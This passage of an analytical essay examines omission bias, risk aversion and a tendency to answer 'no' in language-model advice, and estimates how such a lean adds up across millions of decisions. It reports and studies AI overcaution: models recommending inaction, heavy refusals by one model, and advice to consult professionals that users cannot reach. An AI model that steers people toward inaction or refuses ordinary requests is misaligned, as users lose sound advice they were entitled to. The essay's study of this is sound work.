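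The step from the model's own conduct to what it advises users to do is only a hypothesis. A model may well distinguish between declining to help with a bomb, which leaves the world as it was, and advising someone to keep quiet about fraud, which can do harm. The models' generosity in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's collective action problems counts against the hypothesis, since being generous often meant recommending action. Dolan mentions that training for harmlessness and helpfulness could explain this generosity.

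Researchers could test the hypothesis by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same material, except that one copy's examples include refusals and the other's don't. Both would then answer paired questions about other people's decisions, with the wording varied so that inaction is sometimes the "yes" answer. If only the copy trained on refusals leaned toward inaction, the refusals would be the likely cause. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but it measured attitudes to risk, and choosing a sure amount of money isn't a refusal.

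### Assistants that did not become cautious

Training an assistant does not always make it more cautious. In the 20-token gamble, OpenAI's full-size models went from clear risk aversion in GPT-4.1 to near neutrality in GPT-5.6. Among the older models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo described itself as risk-neutral in every answer and GPT-4o did so in 99% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked an average of $9.56 of its $10 on the favourable bet, more than any other model in the study.

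Claude 3.5 was also one of the four models that favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas, so its training evidently did not produce a single trait of "caution" that governed both kinds of decision.

Ouyang and colleagues found that models with better safety ratings were more risk-averse. However, the safety ranking accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the models' rankings on the questionnaire and about 8% on the investment question, so a developer's safety training poorly predicts how its model will respond to a bet.

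The behavior that training rewards probably matters more than the amount of training. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the obvious way to solve a simple gamble is to calculate its expected value. The same habit of calculating may explain why o1-mini was more likely than GPT-4o to pull the lever in Pfeffer and colleagues' trolley test. These models differ in other ways too, so experiments that change only the prompt better isolate the effect of reasoning.

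### Asking a model to think first

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the eight models in their main OMIT experiment. The researchers had forbidden reasons in the baseline, because writing an explanation might change the preference they wanted to measure. The four alternatives were:

- think step by step, then answer
- state a general moral principle in one sentence, then apply it
- give a tentative answer, make the strongest case for the opposite in one sentence, then give a final answer
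- give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, then give a final answer to the original question

The table shows the averages.

| Prompt | Both-inaction rate | Both-action rate | Consistent pairs | Net inaction tilt (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.300 | 0.062 | 64% | +0.24 |
| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 72% | 0.00 |
| State a principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 68% | +0.10 |
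| Argue the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 54% | +0.35 |
| Imagine the default reversed | 0.567 | 0.013 | 42% | +0.55 |

Step-by-step reasoning removed the average bias but improved consistency much less. The models still contradicted themselves in 28% of pairs, down from 36%. Their remaining errors mostly balanced out, which matters for the total effect of many decisions but helps little for a person who gets one of the inconsistent answers.

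The average of zero also hides large differences between models. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B still had a tilt of +0.30 and GPT-4o-mini one of +0.21. Gemma-3-27B went from +0.25, a lean toward inaction, to −0.20, a lean toward action. Only the two Qwen models ended up close to zero. Developers therefore cannot assume that adding reasoning will make a given model a neutral adviser.

Reasoning worked especially well in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, in which a doctor's colleague is illegally giving poor patients free medicine. In one version, the choice is whether to file a report. In the other, it is whether to withdraw a report that is about to go out. When Llama-3.1-70B had to answer at once, it chose not to act in either version. When it reasoned first, it considered the patients who would lose their medicine in both versions. It then chose not to file the report in the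 first and to withdraw it in the second, so the patients kept their medicine either way.

Across all eight models, Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs in which a model had originally chosen inaction twice. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 pairs became consistent, and in 174 the model still chose inaction twice. In the remaining 73, the model chose to act both times.

Stating a principle first looks less effective in the table only because Llama-3.1-8B's both-inaction rate jumped. Without that model, the average both-inaction rate is about 0.11 for both methods, and stating a principle gives slightly more consistent answers (76% of pairs compared with 74%). The answer format may have caused the jump. In this prompt and the one about the reversed default, the last line had to take the form "Answer 1: yes|no", while the other prompts showed the two possible answers on separate lines. Llama-3.1-8B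 chose inaction twice in about 90% or more of pairs with each of the "yes|no" prompts, and in less than half with the others.

### Why two of the prompts backfired

Surprisingly, asking the models to consider the opposite view, which is standard advice for people who want to avoid bias, made most of them worse. The prompt about the reversed default had an even larger effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that clearly leaned toward action at baseline, went from a tilt of −0.16 to +0.67.

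Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps matters. The two prompts that did not help require a tentative answer before any reasoning. If the model's first answer to a hard question is to recommend doing nothing, it may spend the remaining steps justifying that answer. The two prompts that helped require some reasoning before the first "yes" or "no".

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the models had stuck to their first reactions, their final answers should have been about as biased as in the baseline, where they also answered at once, but they were considerably more biased. Either the later steps added to the bias, or the tentative answers already differed from the baseline answers because the prompt called for more steps. The reversed-default prompt also describes at length what happens "if no one acts", which may have made doing nothing seem more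 important. Comparing the tentative answers with the final ones would help to separate these possibilities, as would testing each prompt without the tentative answer.

The evidence that reasoning works because it uses principles is weaker. Lee and colleagues searched the step-by-step answers for the language of moral principles, such as references to duty. They found it in 61% of the pairs that became consistent, 62% of those that switched to double action, and 45% of those that stayed at double inaction. Thinking in principles seems to move models away from inaction, but it doesn't reliably make them consistent.

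Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to inaction, because reasoning weakened the tendency to answer "no" in several of the models Huang tested.

The baseline forbade reasoning, so its figures describe snap answers. Assistants usually answer requests for advice with several paragraphs, and many current models reason before they write. Models can also state a clear decision in their own words when nobody demands a yes or no. The step-by-step results are therefore closer to ordinary use, and the baseline probably exaggerates how often advice leans toward inaction. The exception may be an assistant that gives its verdict first and then defends it, since models did badly in the tests when they answered in a similar order. A user can avoid that order by asking for the considerations on each side before the recommendation.

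### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it is answering. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They first mapped which gambles the model liked. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with different probabilities. The model chose between two of them, the winner stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the loser. They repeated this 3,000 times. If a model likes gambles *A* and *B* with strengths π(*A*) and π(*B*), it should pick *B* with a probability of

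π(*B*) / (π(*A*) + π(*B*))

The model therefore chooses a gamble 75% of the time when its preference for that gamble is three times as strong as its preference for the alternative. Over many rounds, each gamble appears in the sequence in proportion to the strength of the model's preference for it.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted these preferences. When they added the pattern while the model answered, the model chose risky options more often. Subtracting the pattern made the model more cautious. The test questions included a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

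This result probably doesn't share the problem in CogBias, where subtracting a random pattern reduced biased answers about as well as subtracting the learned one. Here, choices moved in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the pattern's sign, which random interference would not be expected to cause. A pattern of equal size that they derived from words about risk and safety also had little effect on the model's choices.

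The method is an imprecise way to improve advice, though. Zhu and colleagues found that it also affected tasks far removed from gambling, and their tests included the model's ratings of how risky it is to do things like cheat in an exam or forge a signature. A developer who wanted bolder investment advice could end up with an assistant that understates other dangers. The experiment also doesn't test omission bias, since neither option in these gambles is to do nothing.

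Including paired questions in fine-tuning would be a more direct remedy for omission bias and the tendency to answer "no". Developers could reward a model for choosing the same outcome when the default or the wording changes. Raters who see one question at a time can't reward that consistency. Maier recommends something similar for testing, with developers using methods from cognitive psychology to check models for inconsistent answers. Lee and colleagues tested only prompts and leave training to future work.

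Such training would force developers to decide what counts as an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing a cognitive bias is an ethical choice, because people often rely on these shortcuts successfully. It suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. The bias toward answering "no" is easy to classify as an error by that standard, since nobody benefits from advice that depends on whether they asked about leaving or staying. Risk aversion is harder to classify, because it protects people who would struggle to recover from a loss. Omission bias falls between the two. A model trained to choose the same outcome whatever the default would give better advice about a scheduled bank transfer, but it would also lose any principle against interfering in other people's decisions, a principle some users share.

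## Whether the tilt adds up across many decisions

A five-point lean toward inaction would be hard to notice in a single piece of advice. Someone who asks whether to change jobs gets a reasonable answer either way and may ignore it. Across a million decisions, the same lean could still change a large number of them. That number depends on a few quantities that researchers have only partly measured.

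### The size of the total

Suppose a person would do nothing with probability *p*, and a model recommends doing nothing with probability *p* + *t*. If the person moves part of the way toward the advice, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1, they do nothing with probability *p* + *w* × *t*. Only a share *a* of decisions involves a model, so over *N* decisions

extra inactions = *N* × *a* × *w* × *t*

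An invented example has one million decisions, with *a* = 0.2, *w* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.05. Models play a part in 200,000 of those decisions, and the total is 200,000 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 3,000 extra cases of inaction.

The number of inactions would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500 if a million people each had an independent 50% chance of acting. The shift from the tilt grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the random spread grows only with the square root of that number.

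| Decisions | Extra inactions | Random spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 100,000,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

So the shift is too small to notice in a small town, but in a large country it is far larger than chance variation. It still affects only 0.3% of decisions, and a recession could easily change the number of people who quit their jobs by much more.

The best evidence concerns *w*. In the South Korean pension experiment, 37% of the difference in advice carried through to people's own portfolios, so 0.3 is a fair guess for *w*, at least in pension decisions.

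The value of *t* depends on people as well as models. It is half the gap between the model's net inaction tilt and the person's, so *t* = 0.05 requires a gap of 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tilt of +0.17 in OMIT, which gives a *t* of about 0.085 next to a person with no lean. Next to the subjects of the 1991 medical experiment, whose own tilt was about +0.11, it gives only 0.03. (The questions differed, so both figures are rough.)

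Nobody has measured *a*, the share of decisions that involve a model, although there are figures for how often people ask models for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a large sample of conversations sought guidance on what the person should do, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, found a much lower share, 0.93%, in older public chat logs (16,447 of about 1.77 million opening messages). Both figures are shares of conversations, not decisions, so *a* could be much higher or lower.

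### Users who disagree

Other biases partly cancel when users disagree. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one wants to sell it while the other wants to keep it. A model that flatters its users encourages both, so if opinion is evenly divided across many such families, it has little effect on the number of houses sold. A model with an omission bias advises both sisters to leave things as they are for now. This encourages the sister who wants to keep the house and makes the other hesitate, so families keep the house a little more often.

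A lean toward inaction shifts advice in the same direction for everyone who asks. It also adds up across unrelated topics, because whether to sell a house, report a colleague or change a pension fund are all decisions where one option is to do nothing. A political lean, by contrast, affects only questions that touch on politics.

The two tendencies can also occur together. If models mostly endorse what a user already wants, as GPT-5.5 did in the charity experiment, the lean toward inaction mainly affects undecided users, and the average *t* is smaller than tests with isolated questions suggest.

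### When doing nothing brings change

Doing nothing can let a change go ahead, so 3,000 extra inactions do not necessarily mean 3,000 fewer changes in the world. The scheduled surgery that Lee and colleagues describe is one example. Similarly, a tenant who does nothing when a lease runs out may have to move.

Let *d* be the share of decisions in which change is the default. In the example, with *d* = 0.2, 2,400 of the extra inactions keep things as they are. In the other 600, somebody lets a change go ahead that they would otherwise have stopped. The net loss of change is 2,400 − 600 = 1,800, or in general

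net loss of change = *N* × *a* × *w* × *t* × (1 − 2*d*)

At *d* = 0.5 the net loss is zero, and above that a model that favours inaction speeds up change. *d* surely varies widely, and is probably low for marriages and high for companies that are reorganising.

The formula assumes the lean is equally strong in both kinds of decision, but the lean might be stronger when a change is already under way. Suppose *t* is 0.04 when the default is to keep things as they are and 0.09 when the default is change. The average is still 0.05 and the total still 3,000 inactions, but the net loss of change falls to 60,000 × (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.09) = 840.

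Whoever sets the default gains from such a lean. Suppose an energy supplier has a million customers whose contracts are about to end, with *a*, *w* and *t* as before. The lean leads about 3,000 more customers to stay if contracts renew automatically, and about 3,000 more to leave if contracts lapse unless the customer signs again. It therefore adds about 6,000 customers to what the supplier gains from automatic renewal, on top of those it already keeps because people are slow to switch. Employers, governments and software companies also set defaults, some for far more than a million people.

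This is a prediction, since no one has tested how assistants advise people about real renewal clauses. GPT-4o leaned toward the new option in the management scenarios, and a model with that preference might recommend switching suppliers.

### How people phrase their questions

The effect of a tendency to answer "no" depends on the wording of questions. Let *n* be the share of answers that become "no" because of this tendency, and let *q* be the share of questions in which "yes" means acting. Then

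extra inactions = *N* × *a* × *w* × *n* × (2*q* − 1)

If half the users ask "Should I leave?" and half ask "Should I stay?", *q* is 0.5 and the tendency has no effect on the total. If *n* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.9, the tendency adds 2,400 inactions in the example, nearly as many as the omission bias adds.

Researchers don't seem to have counted how often "yes" means acting in real requests for advice, but there are some hints that it is common. Anthropic's examples of what people ask include whether to take a job and whether to move halfway across the world. The economist Steven Levitt once ran a website where people could toss a coin over a life decision. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) lists 30 entries from the site's menu. Of these, 23 set a change against the status quo, and all 23 are worded so that "yes" means the change, as in "Should I quit my job" rather than "Should I keep my job".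 Levitt wrote the menu, so it is weak evidence of how people phrase their own questions.

People may also choose the wording that matches what they already want. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people to write a search term on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Between 9% and 34% of the terms, depending on the topic, were slanted in one direction, and the slant tended to match the person's prior belief, with modest correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. When another 713 people each picked a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, although only 8% said they were trying to confirm their beliefs.

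If requests for advice follow the same pattern, people inclined to leave will tend to ask "Should I leave?" and people inclined to stay will tend to ask "Should I stay?" A model that tends to answer "no" will then tend to advise people against what they are inclined to do. If 70% of the people who ask are inclined to act, *q* is about 0.7 and the example gives 1,200 extra inactions. If most are inclined to wait, the same tendency produces extra actions.

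Adding "right?" to a question makes many models less likely to agree, even though people who add it presumably hope for agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that agreement fell by about 7 percentage points on average. The drop was larger, about 11 points, when the models answered with letters instead of "yes" and "no", so a bias against the word "yes" doesn't explain it.

Many requests, such as "What do I do about my landlord?", have no yes/no form, so a tendency to answer "no" would have little effect on them. Baek and colleagues sorted requests by how specific they were, not by whether "yes" meant change. In their largest set of chat logs, roughly one request in six was long but contained little usable information. Models gave these requests shorter, vaguer answers with fewer concrete recommendations, and did not ask for clarification. Someone who gets no clear recommendation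 may well do nothing, so vague answers could add to inaction even if the model has no omission bias.

Experiments that ask a model a single question are closer to real use than one might expect, at least for health. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, and 55% were one question and one answer. Users asked most often about treatments and lifestyle. Some asked leading questions, which the researchers warn can draw a model into agreeing.

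### When caution calls for action

Risk aversion doesn't consistently favor action or inaction either. The safer option can require action, such as buying insurance or seeing a doctor, or inaction, such as not investing one's savings in a friend's restaurant. The formula for defaults also applies here, so if the safer option requires action in half of all decisions, risk aversion doesn't change the total number of inactions.

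A cautious answer may recommend an action that the person can't take. Anthropic found many high-stakes conversations, on topics such as immigration, medication doses and infant care, in which Claude acknowledged its limits and recommended human guidance. Some users had told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, advice to talk to one is hardly different from advice to do nothing.

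Ouyang and colleagues' warning about underinvestment can't be used to estimate *t* for businesses, because the score it is based on is a poor measure of caution.

### What makes the total smaller

People use models from several companies, and those models can lean in opposite directions. If half the users in the example consult a model with *t* = +0.05 and half consult one with *t* = −0.05, 1,500 more people do nothing in the first half and 1,500 fewer in the second, so the total change is zero. If 70% consult the first model and 30% the second, 1,200 more people do nothing overall. In the OMIT results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+0.17) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (−0.16) would almost offset each other if they had equal numbers of users. But ten of the 13 models leaned toward inaction, so a mixture of models would probably reduce the total without eliminating it.

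On risk, Mikaelson and colleagues raise the "disturbing possibility" that leading models are moving to opposite extremes, either refusing too much or being "stubbornly risk neutral". The case for the first extreme rests mainly on Claude Opus 5.5's refusals, which are poor evidence of risk aversion. Still, when leading models differ this much, they have no shared tilt to add up across the market.

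Companies also replace their models every few months, and OpenAI's full-size models lost nearly all their risk aversion in simple gambles between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. If the tilt reverses from one version to the next, later decisions offset earlier ones in the total, but that doesn't help people who missed an application deadline under the first version. A replacement also changes the advice for all of a company's users at about the same time, whereas human advisers could not all change theirs at once.

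The total also depends on whom people would have asked instead. If half the people who consult a model in the example would otherwise have asked a friend or professional who leans toward inaction just as much, the extra inactions fall from 3,000 to 1,500. If human advisers are more cautious than models, switching to models increases action. The forum commenters in van Nuenen's study, however, were less cautious than the models and told people to leave their partners far more often.

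Anthropic reports that 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned having used another source of support, such as family or a professional. It notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

Markets may respond too. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose the carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings react to their choices. The models agreed with each other to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. Similarly, if advice to stay in a job left employers short of applicants, some might raise pay, which would make moving more attractive.

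### Many people relying on one model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave everyone worse off, even if the algorithm is better than each alternative they had. If one bank wrongly rejects a borrower, another may still lend to them, but if all the banks use the same algorithm, the borrower can't get a loan anywhere.

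A lean toward inaction has a known direction, so it accumulates even when everyone asks a different question. Other shared errors can go in either direction. A model might be too optimistic about nursing careers and too pessimistic about teaching, and over many topics such errors could average out. Their damage comes from many people getting the same wrong answer to the same question.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) calculates the cost when many farms take advice from models that share an error. The farms all apply too much fertilizer or all apply too little, and the cost rises with the square of the combined imbalance, so if twice as many farms adopt the advice, the shared error costs four times as much. The amounts depend on assumed values for the cost of an imbalance and for how much different models' errors coincide.

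Most personal decisions don't interact in this way, so the total loss from 3,000 postponed career changes across a country would probably be about 3,000 times the loss from one. Vaccination is an exception, because each refusal also puts other people at risk.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against judging shared algorithms by a quick analogy with single-crop farming. It doubts that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere, and finds that concern for people's agency can favour either one algorithm or many. A shared model can also be easier to correct than many human advisers, since a company that finds an omission bias in its assistant can fix it for millions of users in one update.

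### Looking for the effect in the real world

No field study has measured whether AI advice has made people act less, or stick with the status quo more often. The closest study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), used Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, to test whether models' errors had spread to human forecasters.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single model. But part of that correlation is automatic, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any knowledge.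 All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common lean.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the community's forecast before November with its forecast in February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but they had also moved toward the truth, as forecasts do when news comes in. A regression separated the two:

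change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model's answer − old forecast)

The estimate of β₂, the models' influence on people, was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), which would mean that people had moved about 2% of the way toward the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it provides little evidence about whether a small influence existed.

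Timing is a bigger problem, because the "after" forecasts could date from as early as February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared and before the three models in the study existed. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy an AI. People who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor may have more reason to follow its advice.

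An AI company could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning users to a version with a known lean or one without it, then later asking both groups what they did. With *w* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.05, the groups would differ by 1.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 17,400 people in each group if roughly half of them would have acted anyway. That is many more people than in any advice trial so far, but few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

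### Levitt's coin tosses

Levitt's coin-toss study suggests that people act too little on major life decisions. If they tended to act too much, even a large shift toward inaction would be harmless or welcome. His website opened in January 2013 and collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Visitors picked a decision they were struggling with, and a virtual coin toss determined whether they were told to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them after two months and after six.

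After two months, people whose coin toss came up for a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than people whose toss came up against it. The difference was 11 points for important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and 36 points for lesser ones, such as going on a diet.

These figures are in effect *w* for advice that contains no information. Levitt notes that they are probably too high for the general population, because his subjects were undecided and had volunteered to let a coin decide. Unlike the coin, a model offers reasons, but if its advice carried only as much weight as the coin did in important decisions, the example's 3,000 extra inactions would fall to about 1,100.

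The coin also allows a fair comparison of happiness. People who quit their jobs differ in many ways from people who stay, but people who get heads differ from people who get tails only by luck. Levitt could therefore calculate

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share changing after heads − share changing after tails)

For important decisions after six months, the estimate was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. The estimates of 5.2 for quitting a job and 2.7 for breaking up were very imprecise. The estimate for less important decisions was close to zero.

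The heads group was only about 0.24 points happier on average. The estimate of 2.15 comes from dividing this by 0.112, the difference in the share who changed, which magnifies the raw difference, and any error in it, about nine times. If hearing "make a change" made people 0.05 points happier for some reason other than changing, that alone would add about 0.45 to the estimate.

There are other reasons for doubt:

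- The subjects were mostly young, male, highly educated fans of Levitt's books and podcast.
- Many did not answer the later surveys. Only 8,159 surveys came in after six months, partly because the project ended before everyone's second survey was due.
- Happiness and behaviour were both self-reported, although friends or relatives could confirm some of the answers.
- For important decisions, the gain after two months was only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.50, so the case depends on the six-month results.

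Levitt argues that these problems probably inflate the estimate of the coin's influence on behaviour more than the estimate for happiness. I would still be wary of the exact number, but more confident that change did not make these people much unhappier.

The study is unusually relevant to AI advice because its estimate applies to people so close to undecided that a coin toss could sway them, and a small lean in a model's advice affects the same kind of person. If the estimate is right, an adviser who tips such people toward staying in their jobs and relationships makes them less happy on average. But most of the advice people seek is probably about smaller decisions, for which Levitt found no clear effect on happiness.

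### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Some seemingly excessive inaction is only delay. Two months after the coin toss, Levitt's subjects had made fewer changes than they had predicted, but by six months the shortfall was gone. Delay can be sensible when a choice is hard to undo and more information is on the way.

Suppose that emigrating has an even chance of turning out well, worth +10 to the person, or badly, worth −8. Going now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year subtracts 1 from the value but reveals which outcome to expect. The person then goes only if the prospects are good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average. Waiting is therefore the best option, even though going now is better than never going, which is worth 0.

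Either of two changes to the example would make going now better than waiting. If the person can return home when things go badly, for a total loss of 1, going now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If the extra year reveals nothing, waiting is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

A good adviser would ask whether the choice is reversible and what the person expects to learn by waiting. An adviser with an omission bias recommends waiting in all three versions and is right in only one. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since people who put off having a child, treating an illness or claiming compensation may lose the option.

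### Whether an unbiased adviser would be better

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. Its example is a self-driving car that is heading toward three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased toward inaction keeps going, which is not neutral, but somebody also has to decide what a corrected car should do. A bias is more useful to some people and in some situations than others, so a single correction for users worldwide will suit some of them badly.

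The same difficulty appears in the totals. In the formula, *t* = 0 means that the model favours inaction exactly as much as its users do, so it preserves any omission bias they have and leaves the number of inactions unchanged. Suppose the users resemble the subjects of the medical experiment, with a tilt of +0.11. A model that gave the same advice whatever the default would have a *t* of −0.055 relative to them. In the invented example, it would produce about 3,300 fewer inactions, which is more than the biased model added.

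That shift could well be an improvement for operations and job changes. It would be harder to defend for users who object to intervening on principle, because few of them would know that the model's advice wasn't based on that principle.
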